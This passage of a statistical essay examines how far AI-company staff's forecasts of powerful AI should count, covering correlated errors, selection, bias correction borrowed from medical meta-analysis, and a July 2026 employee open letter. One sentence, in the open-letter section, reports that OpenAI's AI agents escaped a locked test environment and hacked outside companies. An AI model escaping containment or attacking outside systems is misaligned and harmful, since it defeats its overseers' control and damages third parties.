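| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that when experts' errors are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, the upper limits on the precision and value of their combined information tend to be "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this result surprising because it means that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

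*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) estimated $r$ for economists' forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since 1990. The study drew random groups of forecasters, averaged each group's forecasts and compared the averages with actual outcomes. The correlation between forecasters' errors, $r$, was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, 40 forecasters count as about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.5 to 1.7 for inflation. Groups of five to ten got nearly all the benefit of averaging.

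The correlation can be high even if economists don't copy one another. A recession that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, so $r$ includes bad luck as well as shared misjudgment. A war that stopped chip production, for example, would have the same effect on forecasts of AI timelines.

Diebold and colleagues could estimate $r$ because they had half a century of outcomes. A single poll isn't enough to estimate it. If all of a company's staff share a bias that makes their forecasts four years too early, and they otherwise disagree, their answers look just like those of independent experts, because the spread of their answers reflects only the errors they don't share. Any value of $r$ for AI timelines, including the 0.2 used here, is therefore a guess.

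### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every pair of people has the same correlation, that everyone is equally skilled and that the group has no average bias.

Diebold and colleagues prove that even when correlations are unequal, the formula remains exact for groups drawn at random if $r$ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. But a listener can often do better than a random draw. Suppose 90 experts use one method and ten use another, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each camp and zero between them. The plain average of all hundred is worth 2.4 independent opinions. Giving each camp half the total weight raises that to 3.8. Averaging just one expert from each camp would give 2.

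A less skilled expert's opinion can be redundant when their errors are correlated with a better expert's. If one expert's errors have a standard deviation of five years, another's have ten, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the most accurate combination gives the second expert no weight. In principle, a listener could estimate everyone's skill and correlations from past forecasts. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* points out that with little history these estimates add errors of their own, which is one explanation for why simpler methods hold up well. Forecasters of powerful AI have no track record on that question from which to make these estimates.

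A shared bias reduces a group's accuracy the most. Suppose a thousand people make independent errors, but selection has made all their forecasts too early by half a standard deviation of those errors. Their average is only as accurate as the average of about four independent, unbiased opinions. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.2, it is as accurate as the average of about two.

If a listener knows the size of a group's bias only roughly, her uncertainty acts as an error shared by all its members. If people's own errors have a standard deviation of 5 years and her uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of 2.5 years, the correlation between members' errors is $2.5^2/(5^2+2.5^2)$, or 0.2. A thousand staff would then count as about five independent opinions, even if they formed their views separately.

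### Why experts make the same mistakes

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model a judge as someone who combines *cues*, or pieces of information, into an opinion. In their model, the correlation between cues is central to how strongly two judges correlate, which also depends on how many cues there are, how far the judges differentiate between them, what weight the judges give them and how reliable the judges are.

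Two experts who have read different things can therefore still agree. One may watch AI systems' test scores and another may watch AI companies' revenue, but both figures rise when companies spend more on computing. Suppose that any two cues have a correlation of 0.3 and each expert averages a separate set. The experts' opinions then have a correlation of 0.3 if each uses one cue, 0.68 if each uses five, and 0.81 if each uses ten. Well-informed experts can thus agree more than poorly informed ones even if they share no sources.

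This is a correlation between opinions, but the formula for the effective number of independent opinions needs the correlation between errors. Two good thermometers give nearly identical readings all year, though their small errors may be unrelated. If cues move together because they all track how close powerful AI is, agreement is a sign of accuracy. But if investor excitement is moving them, experts who rely on them will make similar errors.

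Experts can also rely on the same model. A hundred forecasters who extend the same trend line will all be wrong if the trend changes, however carefully each one drew the line.

Shared colleagues can lower a group's effective number of opinions without making its average less accurate. Suppose ten forecasters with independent errors talk, and each moves halfway towards the group's average. The correlation between their errors rises from zero to 0.23, and the formula now gives an effective number of 3.2 instead of ten. But the group's average hasn't changed, so it is as accurate as before. The effective number falls because it is measured in units of one member's opinion, and each member, having learned from the others, is now about three times as informative.

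If everyone instead moves halfway towards one admired leader, the average keeps half of the leader's error however many people join. The group is then never worth more than four of the original independent forecasters.

### Agreement that counts once and agreement that counts for nothing

Suppose ten researchers read the same report, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the forecast that AI will do most jobs within five years. All ten come to believe the forecast. A listener who multiplied ten ratios of 3 would get about 59,000, but the correct figure is 3, because all ten opinions rest on the same piece of evidence. If she has already read the report, their agreement adds only whatever they noticed in it that she missed.

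By contrast, if a company fills a panel with ten people because they believe the forecast, their agreement, like the joiners', has a likelihood ratio of 1. The formula can't give this result because it counts any group as at least one opinion, even when the correlation is 1.

To tell these cases apart, the listener can ask what would have happened if the evidence had pointed the other way. The ten readers would have changed their minds, but the company would have had different people on its panel giving the same answer.

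Most groups are somewhere in between. A lab may recruit people who already expect powerful AI soon and then show them all the same unreleased model. The model's results count as one piece of evidence, and how much the staff's earlier views count depends on how the lab chose its staff.

### What a few outsiders add

If errors within a company have a correlation of 0.2, a thousand employees count as 4.98 independent opinions and two thousand count as 4.99. A single outsider with equal skill and independent errors adds one full opinion, about a hundred times as much as the second thousand employees add. An outsider whose errors are twice as large still adds a quarter of an opinion, about 25 times as much as those employees.

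Outsiders' errors are rarely independent, since academics and company staff read many of the same papers. Suppose five academics' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and 0.1 with the staff's. The best combination of the thousand employees and the five academics is then worth 5.8 independent opinions, so the academics still add about 0.8.

To get this benefit, the listener has to give the five academics about 28% of the weight. In a plain average of all 1,005 people, they would have half a percent, and the result would be hardly more informative than the employees' opinions alone. Anyone who adds a few outsiders to a large survey of insiders and reports the overall average loses most of the outsiders' information.

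### Asking people to predict one another's answers

A plain average also wastes what insiders know if they have some evidence in common. Suppose each of a hundred experts has read the same public study and run a private one of equal quality. Each expert's opinion is the average of the two, so it is worth two studies. Together they have 101 studies. But the public study makes up half of every opinion, and averaging the opinions can't reduce its error, so the average is worth only about four studies.

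In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) propose asking each expert for their own estimate and a prediction of the others' average. The difference between the two can show how much the shared evidence has shifted everyone's estimates.

In this example, suppose the public study points to powerful AI in ten years and the private studies average twenty. The experts' estimates average fifteen. Each expert has to guess what the others' private studies found, and their own estimate is the best guess they have. They therefore predict, on average, that the others will say the midpoint of ten and fifteen, or 12.5. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average estimate, $\bar{z}$ the average prediction and $w$ the weight that each expert gives to private evidence. The average of the private studies is

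$$\bar{x} + \frac{\bar{x}-\bar{z}}{w}$$

which gives 15 + 2.5/0.5 = 20. A listener who doesn't know $w$ can make a cautious correction by setting it to 1. This gives 17.5, which is still better than 15.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use a similar idea for questions with a fixed set of answers. Their method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, many Americans wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. "Philadelphia" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and the method rejects it even if it wins the vote.

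Both methods can fail when the group was selected, because they correct for shared evidence but not for who was admitted. Suppose a company hires only people whose private studies pointed to early dates, so the studies of those it hires average twelve years instead of twenty. Its staff estimate eleven years on average. If they don't allow for the hiring and predict as before, they expect the others to say 10.5, and the formula gives twelve. That is the average of the hired people's private studies and leaves out the studies of the people the company didn't hire.

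Asking staff to predict outsiders' answers is worse. If they correctly predict that outside experts will say 15 years, the formula gives 11 + (11 − 15)/0.5 = 3 years. The formula treats the gap between staff and outsiders as a sign that private evidence points to an even earlier date, but hiring produced the gap.

The popularity method fails in a similar way at the company from the earlier example, where 94% of staff believe the forecast if it is correct and 87% if it is wrong. If employees think of the whole profession and guess that about half will agree, belief will be "surprisingly popular" whether the forecast is correct or wrong. If they think of their colleagues and guess about 90%, the method could work in principle, but it would depend on a gap of about three points, which chance alone can produce in a company with fewer than 200 staff.

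### The open letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison gives 1,324 in a later post on his blog.

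The more than a thousand signatures on the frontier lab employees' open letter shouldn't be counted as that many forecasts of short timelines. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the letter's wording because people can sign the letter without endorsing a particular view of the risks or thinking that a slowdown is needed now. The comments he collects vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while his colleague Dean Ball wrote that he doesn't know whether or when slowing down will be necessary.

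The signers agree that the risk is real, so a listener can treat each signature as an opinion on that. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,134 signers count as 4.982 independent opinions and 1,324 count as 4.985. At a correlation of only 0.02, the extra 190 signatures would still raise the count only from 47.9 to 48.2.

How the signers are spread across companies matters more. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. If the signers' errors have a correlation of 0.4 within a company and 0.2 between companies, these people count as 3.7 independent opinions, compared with 2.5 if they all worked for one company.

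The companies aren't fully separate sources, though. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many signers probably had that incident in mind, and it should count as one piece of evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the petition's language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An employer's approval can lead people to sign who otherwise wouldn't have.

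Employers don't seem to have pressed staff hard to sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, or 4% overall. Pressure from management would probably have produced a higher share at OpenAI. Also, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, which they would be unlikely to do if they were signing to please an employer.

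The 4% figure doesn't mean that 96% disagreed, because the letter had no way to record a "no" and some staff may never have seen it. Meng's formula for selection in surveys can't fill this gap, since it applies only when answers can differ. The signatures do show that, at a minimum, more than a thousand people inside these companies take the risk seriously enough to sign. That is strong evidence against the claim that only outsiders and a handful of safety researchers worry about it.

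The headcount is much weaker evidence about the risk itself. It is informative only if fewer people would have signed had the risk been small, and nobody knows how many would have signed in that case. Anthropic's staff signed at five times the rate of Google's. That may reflect what they have seen, but Anthropic also drew many of its early employees from people already worried about AI safety, and its chief executive signed.

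A few signatures may add more than the other thousand. Jakub Pachocki, Jared Kaplan and Shengjia Zhao lead research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each can see results from unreleased models that the other two can't, so their private evidence overlaps less than that of colleagues on the same project. If the correlation between their opinions is 0.1, the three count as 2.5 independent opinions, as many as all 1,116 signers from the four companies would if they shared one employer. But the three also hold some of the largest stakes in the companies whose products the letter concerns.

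## Correcting for sponsorship and allegiance

Adding more people doesn't remove a bias that they all share, so a listener with good reason to think a group is influenced has to correct its forecast. She estimates how biased comparable groups usually are, subtracts that amount, and treats the result as less certain than the original forecast, because her estimate of the bias could be wrong.

### Moving the date and lowering its weight

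In an invented example, staff at AI companies give a median date of 2029 for AI that can do most jobs. The listener gives that date a standard error of two years, which is the typical error she would expect if she trusted the staff completely. It includes mistakes that colleagues share. From comparable cases, she expects their date to be three years too early. Zero or six years wouldn't surprise her, so she gives the three-year estimate a standard deviation of three years.

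Her corrected date is 2032. Its error now has two parts, the staff's own error and her error about their lean. If the two are unrelated, their variances add:

$$2^2 + 3^2 = 13$$

The corrected forecast has a standard deviation of about 3.6 years. When forecasts have independent errors, the most accurate average gives each one a weight of 1 divided by its variance. The staff's weight therefore falls from 1/4 to 1/13, or about 31% of what it was. In general, if $s$ is the standard error of the forecast and $\tau$ is the uncertainty about the shift, the forecast keeps a share of its weight equal to

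$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

This formula doesn't include the expected shift, so a group whose forecasts run ten years early, give or take one, deserves more weight after correction than a group that is probably unbiased but could be off by three years in either direction.

| Uncertainty about the shift | Weight kept if the standard error is 2 years | Weight kept if the standard error is 6 months |
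|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 80% | 20% |
| 3 years | 31% | 3% |
| 6 years | 10% | 1% |

A precise poll loses the most information to uncertainty about the shift. Cutting the poll's standard error from two years to six months would make it sixteen times as informative if taken at face value, but only 1.4 times as informative with three years of uncertainty about the shift. Learning the shift to within one year would help far more than polling more staff.

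Suppose outsiders forecast 2045 with a standard error of four years. At face value, the two forecasts combine to 2032. If the listener adjusts only the staff's date, the combined date falls between 2034 and 2035. If she also gives the staff's forecast less weight, the combined date is 2038.

### How the correction works in medicine

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several studies of the same question. Reviewers often set a minimum standard, throw out the studies below it and treat the rest as if they were perfect. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, keep the weaker studies but correct each one for its likely bias.

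They find *internal* biases by comparing each study with an imaginary perfect version of itself, and *external* biases by comparing that perfect version with the question they want to answer. In Anthropic's August poll, the low response rate and the staff's shares could cause internal bias. The poll also has an external bias for a listener who wants to know when AI will do most jobs, because it asked about a Nobel-level discovery. That bias would remain even if the staff were perfectly candid.

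Several assessors then judge the size of each bias. Turner and colleagues ask them what effect a study would appear to show if the treatment did nothing. For AI staff, assessors could estimate how much earlier the staff's published date would be than outsiders' if both groups privately knew and expected the same things. Each assessor marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it, because people judge moderate ranges better than near-certain ones. The midpoint becomes the expected shift and half the width becomes its standard deviation. A range from zero to six years early would give the invented example's expected shift of three years and standard deviation of three years.

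Turner and colleagues tried this on an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, who can develop antibodies that endanger later babies. NICE, which advises the UK's health service on treatments, had relied mainly on the two most relevant of 11 studies. Turner and colleagues used eight, only one of which was a randomized trial. Before correction, the injection appeared to multiply a woman's odds of developing antibodies by 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46). After correction, the estimate was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). It fell by about 10%, but its variance almost tripled. The two studies that NICE had mainly relied on lost the most precision.

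The four assessors, who were also the paper's authors, reached similar results separately (0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31). This is only mildly reassuring, since they had met beforehand to agree on each study's flaws.

Turner and colleagues treat biases that add a fixed amount differently from biases that multiply the effect. The distinction matters a great deal for forecast dates. In 2026, correcting a forecast of 2029 to 2032 could mean adding three years or doubling the wait. Applied to a forecast of 2050, the first correction gives 2053 and the second gives 2074.

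Multiplying also keeps the range from including dates that have already passed. A standard deviation of 3.6 years around 2032 gives a 95% range of 2025 to 2039, which includes such dates. If the listener instead works with the logarithm of the wait, and gives it a standard error of 0.5 and an uncertainty about the shift of 0.75, the staff still keep 31% of their weight and the 95% range is 2027 to 2061.

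### Why more biased studies help so little

Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*, estimate bias from past meta-analyses instead of asking assessors. They compare trials with a particular flaw to trials without it, and use the typical difference to correct flawed trials in a new meta-analysis.

In their model, bias varies from one flawed trial to the next, and the average bias also varies from one meta-analysis to the next. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each flawed trial, $\eta$ the spread of bias between trials and $\phi$ the spread between meta-analyses. If the overall average bias is known, the variance of the corrected average of $n$ flawed trials is

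$$\frac{\sigma^2+\eta^2}{n}+\phi^2$$

Adding trials reduces the first term but not the second. Welton and colleagues conclude that flawed trials are likely to add little precision, "however numerous or large their size", unless sound trials are scarce.

That exception may apply to AI timelines, because few people without ties to an AI company have seen its unreleased models. Forecasts by the company's staff can therefore deserve some weight even after a heavy correction.

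The formula also matters when a listener combines polls from several companies. Suppose she has three polls, each with a standard error of two years, and her uncertainty about each company's shift has a standard deviation of three years. If her errors about the three shifts are independent, the average of the polls has a variance of 13/3, or 4.3. But if the companies pay and recruit in the same way, she is probably wrong about all three shifts in the same direction. If those errors are identical, the variance is 4/3 + 9, or 10.3, not much lower than the 13 for a single company. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such links between studies and therefore gives the studies too much weight.

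### Estimating the shift

Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe three sources for estimates of bias: expert opinion, outside data and statistical modelling. There is generally little outside data on how far a given flaw distorts a result, although such data would seem the best source. One method they review assumes in advance that bias favors the treatment the study's sponsor sells, and estimates the size of that bias from the data.

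Experts can judge each study's particular flaws, but collecting their opinions takes longer than using published data, and they often disagree. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019) asked 12 specialists to judge the bias in trials from two meta-analyses. When the specialists saw only a summary of each trial, differences between the trials accounted for 16% of the variation in their answers in one meta-analysis and 19% in the other. Most of the rest came from differences between the specialists. When the specialists also saw how biased similar past trials had been, the share from differences between trials rose to between 53% and 81%.

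Some of that improvement may be due to anchoring. None of the specialists gave a range that went beyond the curve on their sheet, and people who start from the same curve will agree whether or not it fits the trial. The final results were also similar whichever method Rhodes and colleagues used. The odds ratio for antidepressants in physically ill patients was 2.56 before correction and between 2.24 and 2.30 afterwards.

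*Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* reports a harder test, in which assessors were shown the pairs of trials that differed most in bias according to a statistical model and asked which trial was worse. They rated the two trials equally biased in 68% of pairs. When they chose one, their choice matched the model's 79% of the time for two of the flaws, but only 59% and 56% of the time for the other two, where chance would give 50%.

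Nobody has a set of past AI forecasts that would show how far company staff usually shift. The experiments that randomly assigned people to sides are one substitute. The debaters ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and the forensic experts as much as 0.85 standard deviations apart. Each side is on average half the gap from the middle, so if AI forecasts have a standard deviation of ten years, those gaps correspond to shifts of roughly one to four years. An expected shift of three years is therefore reasonable, with a large uncertainty because the experiments lasted days and jobs last years.

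### Researchers who favor a therapy

Psychotherapy researchers often test a therapy that they invented, practise or teach. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, reviewed 29 treatment comparisons and rated the researchers' allegiance from their publications, from colleagues who knew them well, and from the researchers' own reports. Together the three ratings explained 69% of the variance in which treatment did better.

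That figure is probably far too high as a general estimate. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and results, which is about 7% of the variance. The higher figure comes from only 29 comparisons, and reviews start with finished studies. Researchers may come to prefer a therapy because it won, so allegiance ratings made afterwards may partly reflect the result. The correlation in a meta-analysis also depended partly on the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance biases results.

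A correlation can be converted into a rough shift. If half the comparisons came from supporters of one therapy and half from supporters of its rival, a correlation of 0.262 would put the two sets of results about 0.54 standard deviations apart, or 0.27 on each side of the middle. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations would move forecasts with a standard deviation of ten years by a little under three years.

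But Leykin and DeRubeis argue in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009) that the correlation may reflect earlier evidence or selection rather than bias. A researcher who has read ten trials in which one therapy did better has good reason to prefer it, and an eleventh trial with the same result may be correct. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* also distinguishes allegiance as a possible confounder from allegiance as a proven cause.

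Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether researchers prefer certain therapies because those therapies work better. They analyzed 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which all work about equally well. If better results explained researchers' preferences, allegiance should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variance in outcomes.

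This is good evidence that some of the association is bias, but it doesn't show that the bias is large. The results of these comparisons varied little, so 12% of their variance is a small amount. Researchers may also deliver the version they prefer more skillfully, in which case its better results would be real in their clinics but would mislead readers about how well it works elsewhere.

The link between researchers' allegiance and their results seems to depend on study quality. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), which covers 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, the link was stronger in the weaker studies. The conceptual quality of the treatments accounted for part of the link, which suggests that some researchers tested their favorite against a poorly designed rival. In Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues' *Allegiance Bias and Therapist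 Effects* (2011), investigators who favored different treatments for binge eating ran one trial together at several sites, and the treatments didn't perform differently from site to site. One trial can't rule out a small effect, but it supports a smaller correction for forecasts that people with opposed interests produced together.

Readers often can't correct for allegiance because they don't know what the researchers prefer. *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou, 2015) examined whether published studies disclose this. Most don't, according to National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, which also reports that effects were about 30% larger when an author had an allegiance to the therapy.

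### Using drug trials as a benchmark

In a 2017 review, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favorable results 1.27 times as often and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

These ratios don't determine the size of the shift, which also depends on how many independent studies favor the drug. If 50% of independent studies favor it, a ratio of 1.27 means that 63.5% of sponsored ones do, which on a bell curve is a shift of 0.35 standard deviations. If 70% of independent studies favor it, the same ratio means that 89% of sponsored ones do, and the shift is 0.70. Part of the difference may also come from companies' knowledge, since a company has reason to pay for large trials of drugs it already expects to work.

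The ratios still help in judging whether a proposed discount is plausible. In the Anthropic survey, 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Multiplying 39% by the Cochrane ratio gives about 50%. Anyone who attributes the whole gap to sponsorship is claiming an effect far bigger than the average in medicine, and would need separate evidence.

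### Correcting for the same lean twice

A listener who subtracts a shift from an expert's forecast has to make sure that the shift doesn't include the effect of the expert's knowledge. In another invented example, staff forecast 2029 and outsiders forecast 2041. Of the 12 years between them, three come from influence, four from selection and five from what the staff have learned at work. The listener should correct only for the seven years from influence and selection, which moves the staff's forecast to 2036. The corrected forecast is still five years earlier than the outsiders' because of what the staff have learned, which is the most useful information they can offer.

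If the listener takes the whole 12-year gap as the shift, she moves the staff's 2029 to 2041, which is the outsiders' date. If she then averages the two dates, two sources seem to support 2041, but she has used only one. Something similar can happen in psychotherapy research. Winter (2010) notes in *Allegiance revisited* that differences between therapies may almost disappear once reviewers take allegiance into account. Those differences may never have been real. But if researchers had come to prefer the better therapies, removing the effect of allegiance would remove real differences too.

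A listener can easily correct for selection twice. After making the 12-year correction, she might read that believers are more likely to join AI companies and add another four years for selection. Her corrected staff forecast would then be 2045, later than anyone in the example believes. She could also count uncertainty twice. If she already treats a thousand staff as five independent opinions because she is unsure of their shared bias, adding the variance of the shift would discount their forecasts twice for the same doubt.

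People also correct for their own bias. An employee who expects powerful AI in 2029, but worries that her colleagues have made her too excited, might tell a survey 2032. If a listener then adds three years for the same bias, the forecast becomes 2035. Asking staff whether they have already adjusted their answers would help, although most people can't say exactly by how much.

Another mistake is to estimate the bias from the forecast itself. A listener who expects 2045 may hear 2029 and conclude that the forecaster is biased by 16 years. With that reasoning, no forecast could change her mind. Turner and colleagues warn assessors against judging a study's bias by the size of its result, and suggest hiding the results from them where possible. A listener can do the same by writing down the shift and its uncertainty before she looks at the staff's answers.

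### How people react to a known interest

In a theory that the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published in 1986, buyers correctly discount what a seller says without using a formula. The seller knows the quality of a product and can't lie about it, but may keep quiet or be vague. Buyers know this and assume the worst that fits what the seller has said. If a product scores 9 out of 10 but the seller says only that it scores "at least 6", buyers treat it as a 6. The seller therefore does better to reveal the 9. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on down, so buyers learn the true quality even when the seller would prefer to hide it.

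This requires buyers to know what the seller wants and to be able to check the claim. An AI company's published test score comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, if outsiders can rerun the test. A forecast doesn't, because nobody can show for years that it was wrong, and an employee can give any date without technically lying. Milgrom and Roberts also considered buyers who don't see through the seller. These buyers can sometimes still learn the truth when informed parties with opposed interests compete, which is a reason to hear from a company's critics as well as its staff.

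Real readers are often less suspicious than the theory assumes. Before their paper testing analysts' sincerity, Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied how investors on the New York Stock Exchange traded after analysts' recommendations. Large traders treated each recommendation as worse than its label, buying after a "strong buy", doing nothing after a "buy" and selling after a "hold". They discounted even more when the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares. Small traders took the labels literally, buying after both kinds of "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". They may have been naive, or finding out about an analyst's ties may not have been worth it for a small trade.

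Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't reliably correct for it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a better look sent each of them a suggestion. When the advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, their suggestions averaged about $16. When they earned more if the guess was high, the average was about $20, and when the guessers also knew about this incentive, it was about $24. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but by less than the advisers had raised their suggestions. With disclosure, the guessers earned less and the advisers earned more.

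The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or they may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Either could happen with AI staff, though the experiment used strangers with no reputation to protect. When Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her, she gives them a reason to discount her opinion but doesn't tell them how much to discount it, and the guessers in the coin experiment misjudged how much.

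Readers can also discount sponsored research without regard to its quality. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and source of funding. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The discount was about the same for rigorous trials as for sloppy ones, even though a rigorous design leaves a sponsor much less room to influence the result.

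## Weighing the reasons instead of the people

In Kesselheim's experiment, doctors discounted a rigorous company-funded trial as heavily as a sloppy one. A doctor who read the methods closely could have done better by judging each trial on its design and data, whoever paid for it. It seems that any expert's reasons can be judged the same way. If a mathematician publishes a valid proof, the theorem is true, even if he owns shares in a company that depends on it.

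On this view, a listener needs a discount only when she takes somebody's word. Let $R$ stand for an expert's reasons and $X$ for the expert's believing the claim $H$. If the listener knows the reasons and has judged them correctly, the belief adds nothing:

$$\frac{P(X \mid R, H)}{P(X \mid R, \neg H)} = 1$$

An expert's temperament or salary may have made the reasons more convincing to them, but neither depends on whether the claim is true, so a listener who is weighing the reasons can ignore both.

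This works only if she can judge the reasons, and she may still reach the wrong conclusion if she has heard only one side. Few people can judge the reasons on hard questions. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, made with an unreleased version of Claude. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, writes that mathematicians are still debating what was and wasn't achieved. Most people can't follow the proof and will have to rely on the mathematicians' judgment. That is still much better than relying on Anthropic's, since the mathematicians work at many institutions and any of them could build a reputation by finding a gap.

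Nobody can settle a forecast of powerful AI this way. The arguments for short timelines consist of trend lines, estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development, and judgments about which obstacles will matter. A reader could find all of these arguments sound and still be misled because she never heard the others.

### Which arguments people find and spread

In a 2023 essay on why he doubted very high estimates of the risk from AI, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI would be dangerous, while no comparable group had put the same effort into finding arguments against. A reader who weighed all the available arguments would therefore be weighing a lopsided collection, even if nobody had deceived anyone. In the comments, he pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid staff to explain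 its worries, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to explain why MIRI was wrong.

Suppose there are ten good arguments for a claim and ten against it, and each should double or halve a reader's odds. All twenty together should leave her odds unchanged. But a hundred people look for arguments in favor and find eight, while a handful look for arguments against and find two. The reader checks all ten and correctly judges them sound, so she raises her odds by a factor of 64. She could correct for this if she knew that one side had found four-fifths of its arguments and the other a fifth, but nobody can count the arguments that haven't been found.

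Selection also affects who finishes reading. The economist Philip Trammell discussed this in a 2019 post, *But have they engaged with the arguments?* Suppose the case for a claim takes five long essays to make, and after each essay a fifth of the remaining readers decide the claim is wrong and stop. Of 1,000 people who start, 328 finish, and all of them are convinced. Someone could then truthfully say that everyone who has read the whole case accepts it, though about two-thirds of those who started reading rejected it.

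Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied to Sempere in the comments. He argued that people had been debating AI risk for decades, with plenty of advocates on both sides, so selection mostly means a reader has to spend a few more minutes searching for the missing arguments. This is a good reply for arguments that somebody has already written down, but it doesn't help with arguments that nobody has looked for or that would take a year of experiments to make.

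Bensinger's point about counting arguments is stronger. Another commenter had set one hopeful post by Bensinger against the much larger body of writing in which MIRI emphasized the danger. Bensinger answered that an organisation that was right would also produce many arguments for its view, so their number proves nothing by itself. A critic also needs some account of how the organisation came to its view and what it would have published if the evidence had pointed the other way. Bensinger supplied part of that account. MIRI began as a project to speed up the arrival of powerful AI, and its founder came to think AI dangerous only after he examined his assumption that it would go well. Its first large donor lost interest when he found the group too gloomy. So money probably didn't create MIRI's pessimism, although people who shared that pessimism may have been more likely to join afterwards.

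Bensinger also thought the most important selection effect favored the other side. Machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk, and they have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe. But he added that academics are mostly rewarded for ignoring the subject, and that machine learning researchers keep quiet about it because they want to look respectable. Researchers who keep quiet don't write the counterarguments that Sempere complained were missing. By 2026 the doubters had more powerful allies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump among those who disagreed with calls to slow AI development, but their disagreement doesn't show that anyone was paying researchers to look for errors in the case for danger.

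### The specialists who believe in God

Philosophy of religion is a useful test because its specialists know centuries of arguments on both sides. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed staff at 99 leading philosophy departments. Of the 931 who answered, 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism, the view that God exists, and 72.8% accepted or leaned towards atheism. Among the 47 who specialized in philosophy of religion, 72.3% accepted or leaned towards theism.

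The specialists may be right. They have studied the arguments for God's existence more closely than their colleagues, and theists among them can say that most atheist philosophers haven't engaged with the best ones. If this explained the whole difference, specialists would have started out much like other philosophers and changed their minds as they read. About 11.5% of philosophers outside the field were theists, so study would have to convert roughly 69% of the non-theists who took up the subject to reach the specialists' 72.3%.

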